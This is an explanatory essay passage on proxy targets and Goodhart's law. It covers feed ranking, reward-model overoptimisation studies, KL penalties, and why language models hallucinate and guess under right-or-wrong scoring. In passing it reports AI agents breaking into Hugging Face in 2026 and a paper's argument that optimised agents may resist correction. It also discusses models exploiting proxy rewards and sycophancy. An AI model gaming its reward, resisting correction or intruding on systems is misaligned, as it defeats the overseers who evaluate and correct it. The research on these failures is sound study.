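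Investigations can also change the outcome that the model is trained to predict. If an investigation leads to support that keeps a family together, the data show a child who did not go into care, and a model that ignores the support will treat similar families as low risk. Coston and colleagues warn that it will screen out the families who are likely to benefit from that support. An alternative label is whether anyone reports the child again, which the agency can observe even if it doesn't investigate. But this label is also biased, because poorer families and families of colour are more likely to be reported again regardless of the true risk.

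### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting a tweet, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. This is a reasonable way to serve users if they engage with what they want to see.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

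Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much ratings vary), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side. Engagement was therefore, on average, a tolerable proxy for what people said they wanted, but a bad one for politics. An overall satisfaction score would have hidden this difference, much as accurate cost predictions hid the gap in health.

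The audit measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether a feed changes people's opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that tested this by randomly assigning almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on party loyalty, well-being or affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one).

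Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the political shift. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed. The finding also complicates Milli and colleagues' comparison. They acknowledge that the accounts a person follows may partly reflect the algorithm's earlier suggestions, so a chronological feed does not reliably show what someone would have chosen without the algorithm.

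Other researchers have tried replacing engagement with a different target. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. It assigned 9,386 users to a control group or to one of five new ranking methods. One method promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted articles from credible news sources.

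Across all five methods, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, a small change, but equal to about two and a half years of the recent American trend. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute. If X was trying to maximise time spent, its ranking was not doing so as well as it could, at least on desktop computers, where the experiment took place.

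The new targets were also imperfect proxies. Stray and colleagues found that users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the news method and another that showed people politically surprising posts. The news method was meant to increase knowledge of the news. It had no significant effect on knowledge, but it had the useful effect of reducing polarisation.

A recommender can also learn from an attempt to improve it, with unintended results. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary campaign, which was meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended, which the paper calls a backfire. More engagement could be good or bad for users, but a system that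 learns only from engagement cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Stated preferences are a proxy too

Critics of engagement ranking often want feeds to follow what users say they want, but a survey answer is only another measurement. People may not know what they want, or may describe the reader they would like to be. What they want may also be bad for others.

Milli and colleagues' own data support part of this reply. They re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's answers and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely fixed this, but that rule adds a value judgement to what users asked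 for.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) is more encouraging. The news feeds that young adults arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than a random ordering did, but still contained a similar amount of material from across the political spectrum. In both studies, people chose from only a small pool of posts, so neither shows what would happen if a platform ranked everything by stated preference.

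The way people state their preferences also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), one group described what they wanted in an interview, and 48 percent preferred the resulting feed while 29 percent preferred the baseline. Another group chose from a structured set of manual options, and their preferences split almost evenly. This difference suggests that stated preferences do not directly show what people want.

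Similar problems arise when people judge AI responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's stated priorities matched their broader pattern of judgements about qualities in the responses, but on average had almost no relation to the text features researchers had chosen to represent those qualities. Either the text features or the stated priorities could be at fault. Requests about length, however, did track how much weight people gave to length. The paper recommends judging a preference report by its intended use, because a report that explains someone's past choices may be poor at predicting their next one.

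Stated preferences are a proxy, as the reply says, but that doesn't justify optimising for engagement. When two proxies for the same thing disagree, at least one of them is missing something, and a platform that records only engagement cannot detect the disagreement. It is hard to decide which proxy to trust. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, which nearly all agreed. For feeds, the available measures conflict. Some of the new rankings reduced polarisation but made people's reported experience worse, and we cannot determine by further measurement how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

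## Why harder optimisation can widen the gap

A decent proxy for a goal can become a poor one when a system optimises the proxy hard. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

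Neither version gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four, which often occur together:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A rule that predicts wind speed from height near the ground fails above the atmospheric boundary layer.
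- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching anybody anything.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

The regressional variant is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose a hundred candidate answers have true values, V, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody can observe V, so a builder picks the answer with the highest proxy score, P. Each P is V plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance σ².

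The largest of a hundred draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have variance 1 + σ², so the highest score should be about 2.51 × √(1 + σ²). That is 3.55 if the error has variance 1, and 7.93 if it has variance 9.

To find the true value behind a score p, consider each value v that could have produced it. The candidate must have a true value of v and an error of p − v, so the probability of v is proportional to:

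exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(p − v)²/2σ²)

This is largest where v = (p − v)/σ², which rearranges to v = p/(1 + σ²). The curve is itself a normal distribution, so its peak is also its mean:

E[V | P = p] = p/(1 + σ²)

With error variance 1, true value makes up half of the winning score, or 1.77. With error variance 9, it makes up only a tenth, or 0.79. A builder who could observe V directly would get a true value of 2.51.

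Optimising harder here means choosing from more candidates:

| Candidates | Winning score (error variance 1) | Its true value | Winning score (error variance 9) | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.18 | 1.22 |

The gap between score and true value widens in both cases, from 4.4 to 11 when the error variance is 9. But the true value also keeps rising, so the builder never does worse by searching further. The score remains useful for choosing, although it becomes a less accurate estimate of true value.

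*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid it. Both are right. A builder who knows the error variance, σ², can divide every score by 1 + σ² to correct the estimates, but this shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so the same candidate still wins.

### When the error has a heavy tail

The outcome changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V is distributed as before, but the error exceeds any size x above 1 with probability 1/x³. The error's variance is only 0.75, smaller than that of either normal error. About one candidate in ten scores above 3, and these candidates have an average true value of about 1.3. The average falls to 0.3 for the roughly one in a thousand that score above 10, and to 0.03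 for the one in a million that score above 100, which is hardly better than a candidate picked at random.

A true value of 10 practically never occurs, but an error of 10 occurs once in a thousand draws. An enormous score therefore almost always comes from an enormous error, and a mediocre candidate is about as likely to have one as a good candidate.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They assume that the error is independent of true value, that it has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and that the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter. As the cut-off on the proxy rises, the expected true value of whatever passes it then falls back to the population average. They also prove that expected true value instead rises without limit if the error is independent, its tail is light enough, and true value has no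 upper limit.

When a proxy's error is not independent of the true value, selecting for high proxy scores can make outcomes worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst outcomes. In that case, as the proxy is pushed higher, the true value of the selected outcomes falls without limit.

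They also simulate a simple recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them, an effect the proxy underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, estimated and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good. The version with the highest estimate, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this as evidence about real feeds, but it does show that the version with the highest estimate can be far from the best even when the overall correlation is good.

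Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dependence between goal and error is not always harmful. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the proxy even when goal and error are correlated. They call this case benign. The correlation between proxy and goal still shrinks towards zero among the top candidates, so a weak correlation there is not in itself a reason to stop optimising. They also give an example with heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal, in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is lighter. The thickness of the tail is therefore an incomplete guide when error depends on the goal.

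### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also fail without any measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot optimises a proxy that measures some of these attributes perfectly and omits the rest. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so eventually the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

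"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives the example of a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of their squares to 100 or less. The best balance is 5 of each, for a true value of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the proxy is highest when those two are at about 7.1 and the others are at zero, for a true value of about 14.1. If the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the recommender takes resources away from the attributes the proxy omits.

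Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited damage. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the world stays within its resources and utility stays above a fixed level. Roughly, this condition means that no amount of revenue can make up for an unlimited loss of well-being.

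The theorems assume that the robot optimises completely and that everything people care about competes for the same resources. Neither assumption is quite true of a real recommender, and some good qualities can be improved without making others worse. The paper also finds that the person can gain if the proxy can refer to the full state of the world, or if people update the proxy as the robot works.

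A proxy would be safe under any amount of optimisation if raising it could never lower the true reward. In 2022 Skalse and co-authors defined such a proxy as unhackable. According to the summary by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, this condition is very restrictive because, trivial cases aside, an unhackable proxy must rank every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true reward.

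Suppose true value counts speed and care equally, but the proxy counts speed double. A change that gains two units of speed and loses three of care raises the proxy by one and lowers true value by one. If a system can trade the two freely, any difference in the weights makes such a trade possible, though this does not establish how likely training is to find one.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

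Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a model in place of human raters. This "gold" standard was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

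They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the example of a hundred candidates. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and wrote d for its square root. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

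reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

Normally distributed, independent error cannot explain the curves alone, because the gold score would then have kept rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute part of α to the regressional variant and most of β to the extremal one. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The extremal explanation fits their finding that larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000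 comparisons learned almost nothing.

The researchers did not expect the adversarial variant, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are a good reason to take that warning seriously. The gold model also stood in for people, so the experiment could not detect any gap between raters' choices and what users want.

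*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to training without a separate reward model, the Tulu team's approach. It finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits there too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Leaving out the reward model therefore did not remove the problem. Correcting for length did not remove it either, and may have made it worse.

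Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and K is the permitted KL divergence. The square root arises because the expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and choosing the best of n answers uses a divergence of about log n. The formula also implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimising.

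For Aouad and colleagues' smallest proxy, the √(log M) curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained almost as much, at 99.0 percent, so the theory supports the square root more than this fit does. Either way, extra data helps slowly. Increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. They have not yet tested the formula with human ratings or with models trained against the proxy.

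### Staying close to the starting model

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual KL penalty worked just like stopping training early. At any KL divergence from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa and colleagues prove that penalising a model for diverging from its starting point can fail altogether if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores are not too rare to begin with. An answer that scores a million raises the average score by ten if the model gives it once in 100,000 replies. With a heavy tail, a change like this barely increases the divergence. The model can therefore earn an enormous average reward while staying close to its starting point and being no more useful than before.

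To test whether this happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. On ordinary generated text, the scores from the model they tested most closely looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. A model that gave the best of these strings in one reply out of a hundred would gain about 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of about 13. Choosing the best of a hundred answers produces a divergence of only 3.6. These reward models therefore seem safe from this failure, though the researchers doubt that the models' errors are independent of true value, as the reassuring theorem requires.

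In 2025, Laidlaw and co-authors defined a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, meaning the way some existing system behaves. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, Laidlaw's team found conditions under which this correlation supports guarantees for a new system, provided that training keeps it close to the reference. The way closeness is measured matters. Kwa and colleagues report that the team found a penalty on differences between actions could be ineffective, and proposed penalising differences in how often the system ends up in each situation. This makes sense for a car, where a slight change in steering at every moment can lead to a different road. But Kwa and colleagues add that heavy-tailed reward can defeat this penalty too if it is still a KL divergence.

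### When optimising a proxy still helps

Optimising a proxy usually helps at first, and sometimes it helps indefinitely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this depends heavily on the tails of the distributions. Suppose the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, like the 1/x³ error above. By their rule of thumb, a proxy with a 0.99 correlation to the goal is then safe for picking the top 14 percent of candidates, but not for anything stricter. Picking the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 is safe until selection is as strict as about one in fifty billion.

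Error with an exponential tail is an intermediate case: with a limited goal, selection increases true value up to a point and then makes no further difference. The most favourable case is a goal with a thicker tail than the error, because the highest scores then mostly come from candidates of exceptional true value, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. This could be true of research ideas if a few are worth vastly more than the rest, but somebody would have to check it for each proxy.

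Where true value peaks and then falls, optimisation is still worthwhile up to the peak. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score. A developer without a gold score can collect fresh human ratings during training and stop training when the ratings begin to fall. These ratings are also a proxy, but they are still a useful check because the training does not optimise them.

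### Can training reach even its stated target?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance where optimisation turns harmful. They begin with the common belief that a trained model satisfies its objective, which they name the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Learning theory divides a model's shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

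A model of limited size cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, which causes approximation error. Training on a limited sample causes estimation error, which is why the cow detector missed cows on sand. Optimisation error remains because training ends before it finds the best possible parameters. In practice, none of these errors is ever zero, so a trained model almost certainly misses its target even if the builder chose the target perfectly.

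The builder's choice of target will be imperfect, because the target is a proxy for what people want. Maier and colleagues apply El-Mhamdi's results to this problem. Whether further optimisation does harm depends on the tail of the difference between proxy and goal, and nobody can measure that tail when the goal can't be written down. Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and expect capable agents under this optimisation pressure to resist correction until people lose control of them. They therefore call for a principled limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

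The first step is correct but proves less than it seems to. An error above zero may be tiny, and missing a flawed target is not always bad. Early stopping, which the paper lists as a cause of optimisation error, is also one of the remedies it proposes. The claim about the default is weaker still. Even if the tails of the difference are unknown, that is no evidence that they are heavy, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. The proposed limit has the same problem it is meant to solve, because a developer who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell how large a safety margin to leave. Maier and colleagues make a stronger argument about the evidence. Every experiment that plots a peak relies on a gold score, and no such score exists for what people want from a general-purpose system.

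### A family of proxies

If no single proxy remains reliable, a builder might use many. In October 2026 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed this approach, which they call Aligned-PAC learning after the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning from examples. Each proxy is a specific requirement with its own measure of loss, set of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. Training aims to minimise the probability that the system fails a requirement drawn at random from the whole population of requirements.

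Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. People often roll through stop signs, so better imitation can mean worse driving. Rare hazards cause a subtler problem. A model that predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than another can get the better average score even if it has an even chance of hitting an obstacle, because hazards are so rare. With separate requirements, a builder can test hazards as much as their importance warrants. The thresholds also mean that once the car imitates people well enough on ordinary roads, further improvement there no longer counts and cannot offset a failure elsewhere. In effect, the thresholds limit how far training pushes each proxy.

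The approach treats alignment as a problem of generalisation. Builders already test a model on examples it was not trained on, and they would also test it on requirements it was not trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many such tests are enough. If losses range from 0 to 1, consider a finished model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5 percent of all requirements. When it is tested on 120 fresh requirements, with 35 examples of each, the chance that it passes all 120 is at most 5 percent. This guarantee needs no assumption about how the model works, but it does not hold if the builder uses the results to adjust the model and then counts the same tests again.

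They also give a training method that repeatedly shifts weight towards the requirements the model is failing. The method provably satisfies all the training requirements under two strong assumptions. Some single model must be able to meet every requirement with room to spare, and ordinary training must find a nearly optimal model for every weighting it encounters. The output is a random mixture of models, and the guarantee covers their average performance, not each model's.

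We don't yet know how many requirements a system must train on before it will satisfy ones it has not seen. Choosing the requirements is a harder problem, because any guarantee holds only for the population of requirements the builder chose. Thousands of near-duplicates would add little, and a quality that appears in none of the requirements is as unprotected as community well-being was in the recommender. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they acknowledge that it might share the blind spots of the system it is helping to test.

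## Language models trained to predict text and asked for facts

People ask language models for facts, but the first stage of training only teaches the models to predict text. A model that predicted text perfectly would still give some false answers, because people write false things.

This stage lowers the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its training text, known as the cross-entropy loss:

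loss = average of −log p̂(x), over texts x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of the training text, and p̂ is the model's estimate of it. Suppose the training text often contains the words "The capital of Australia is", followed by "Canberra" 70 percent of the time and "Sydney" the other 30 percent. If the model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the rest, its average loss at this point is:

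loss = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

| Probability given to Canberra | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where the model's probability matches the frequency in the text. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent has a higher loss than one that gives the right and wrong answers 50 percent each.

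The answer the user sees then depends on how the software picks words. If it always picks the most likely word, the answer is Canberra every time. If it picks at random according to the model's probabilities, three answers in ten are Sydney. If most people who wrote about the subject had got it wrong, even the most likely answer would be false.

Matching the text is still a fairly good way to get true answers, because most of what people write about capital cities is correct. But matching text is different from telling the truth, and hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's mathematical theory does not depend on truth at all. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in that theory is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

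### The cipher experiment

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether text prediction also affects tasks that seem unrelated to it. Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding means moving each letter back, and the procedure is the same for every shift and message.

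A text predictor looks for the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to a product:

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the first factor should determine the answer. But if the model has learned that factor imperfectly, several messages will seem possible, and the second factor will favour whichever looks most like ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones.

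The test used 100 sentences from a news site, a second set made by swapping in less likely words, and a third made by shuffling the words of the second. When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes were often fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

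GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the size of the shift. The most common shifts in web text are 1, which is the simplest illustration, 3, which Julius Caesar used, and 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3 for anyone who has learned the procedure, but GPT-4 decoded only 2 percent of ordinary sentences with a shift of 2, compared with 82 percent with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3.

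GPT-4 sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80 percent of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions far less, only 32 percent of the time. With numbers, where both directions are common, it scored 82 percent for ascending order and 80 percent for descending, so the difficulty with words was not caused by reversing the order in itself.

GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in the researchers' sample of web text. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from their sample. They claim only that rare tasks are harder for these models, not impossible, and their plain prompts did not ask for step-by-step work. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) supports this reading, because the written instructions it generates for a task helped most with the less common shifts.

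In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on o1-preview, a later OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with the same letter. The model also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though it got almost all of both right.

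These results come from older models, so they don't measure how often today's models fail. They show that a training target can affect behaviour on tasks its designers never had in mind, and that later training on a different target can reduce the effect without removing it.

### Why a fluent model invents facts

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by following a procedure, as they can with a cipher. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

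"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and explains it through the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. In the paper's test of this task, half the statements come from the training text, which the paper assumes is free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. The test can be applied to any language model by counting a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods.

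Suppose there are 1,000 falsehoods, so the cut-off is 0.001, and the model gives 100 of them a higher probability than that. It then accepts a tenth of the falsehoods, which is 5 percent of the whole test. When the same model generates text, it produces one of those 100 falsehoods more than 10 percent of the time, because each has a probability above 0.001. Its error rate in generating text is therefore at least twice its error rate in judging statements.

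A model can also fail the test by rejecting true statements, and this leads to falsehoods in a less direct way. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off about as much probability in total as they have in the training text. If true statements are few compared with falsehoods, the true ones below the cut-off can hold only a little of that probability, and falsehoods get the rest. Putting both kinds of mistake together gives the general result:

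generating error ≥ 2 × judging error − (number of true statements ÷ number of falsehoods) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues show that it equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss as one scales the accepted statements' probabilities up or down. If δ is not zero, rescaling those probabilities can lower the loss, so ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. Training therefore tends to produce the calibration that makes these errors unavoidable, even when the training text contains no mistakes.

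The number of errors to expect from a model depends on how many facts appear only once in its training text. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but another person's may appear only in an obituary. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20 percent of the birthdays people ask about will be missing from it. A calibrated model still supplies dates about as often as the text does, so it should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

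The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from that figure. The largest is usually (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is about 12 percentage points when N is a million and 1.5 when N is 100 million, so the guarantee is weak for small collections of facts. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is closer to true of birthdays than of chemistry.

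Some errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", although the question contains the word. A model that processes text as multi-letter tokens does not receive the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a common claim. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, because people don't write "I don't know" that often. The bound therefore applies to models that have only learned to predict text. Later training can break the calibration and teach a model to decline to answer.

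### Marking that rewards a guess

Later training has reduced hallucination but not ended it, and Kalai and colleagues blame how people score models' answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing right. Its expected score is 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know", so it should guess. If the test deducts 3 points for each error, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

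| Response | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with a 20% chance of being right | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| Answer with a 75% chance | 0.75 | 0 |
| Answer with a 90% chance | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes an answer worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75 percent. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

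Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the established benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question. If a test doesn't state its penalty, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. If the threshold is stated, one model can adjust to it and do well under every penalty.

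The argument about benchmarks depends on how much developers train their models to do well on them, which the paper does not measure. The same right-or-wrong marking can encourage guessing more directly when developers use it in training, as DeepSeek did for R1's reasoning. An honest "I don't know" would then earn no more than a wrong answer, and training would make it less likely whenever another attempt at the same question guessed right. A search engine helps the model with many facts, but this marking still favours a guess when the search finds nothing. Human raters don't necessarily fix the problem, since they can reward sycophancy.

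### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, has built a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models have to answer without search or other tools. The instructions tell them to be clear if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

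The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so an answer is worth giving if it is more likely right than wrong. The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, out of those it did not get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong, which can be much lower.

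Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows the difference between accuracy and hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, it has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined or half-answered another 9. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or roughly 57 percent. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, share the lowest rate, 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 percent.

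How much a model knows and how willing it is to decline a question are separate. Among models with published sizes, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones knew more but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis reported that in September 2026 the lowest rate, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A low rate does not show that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

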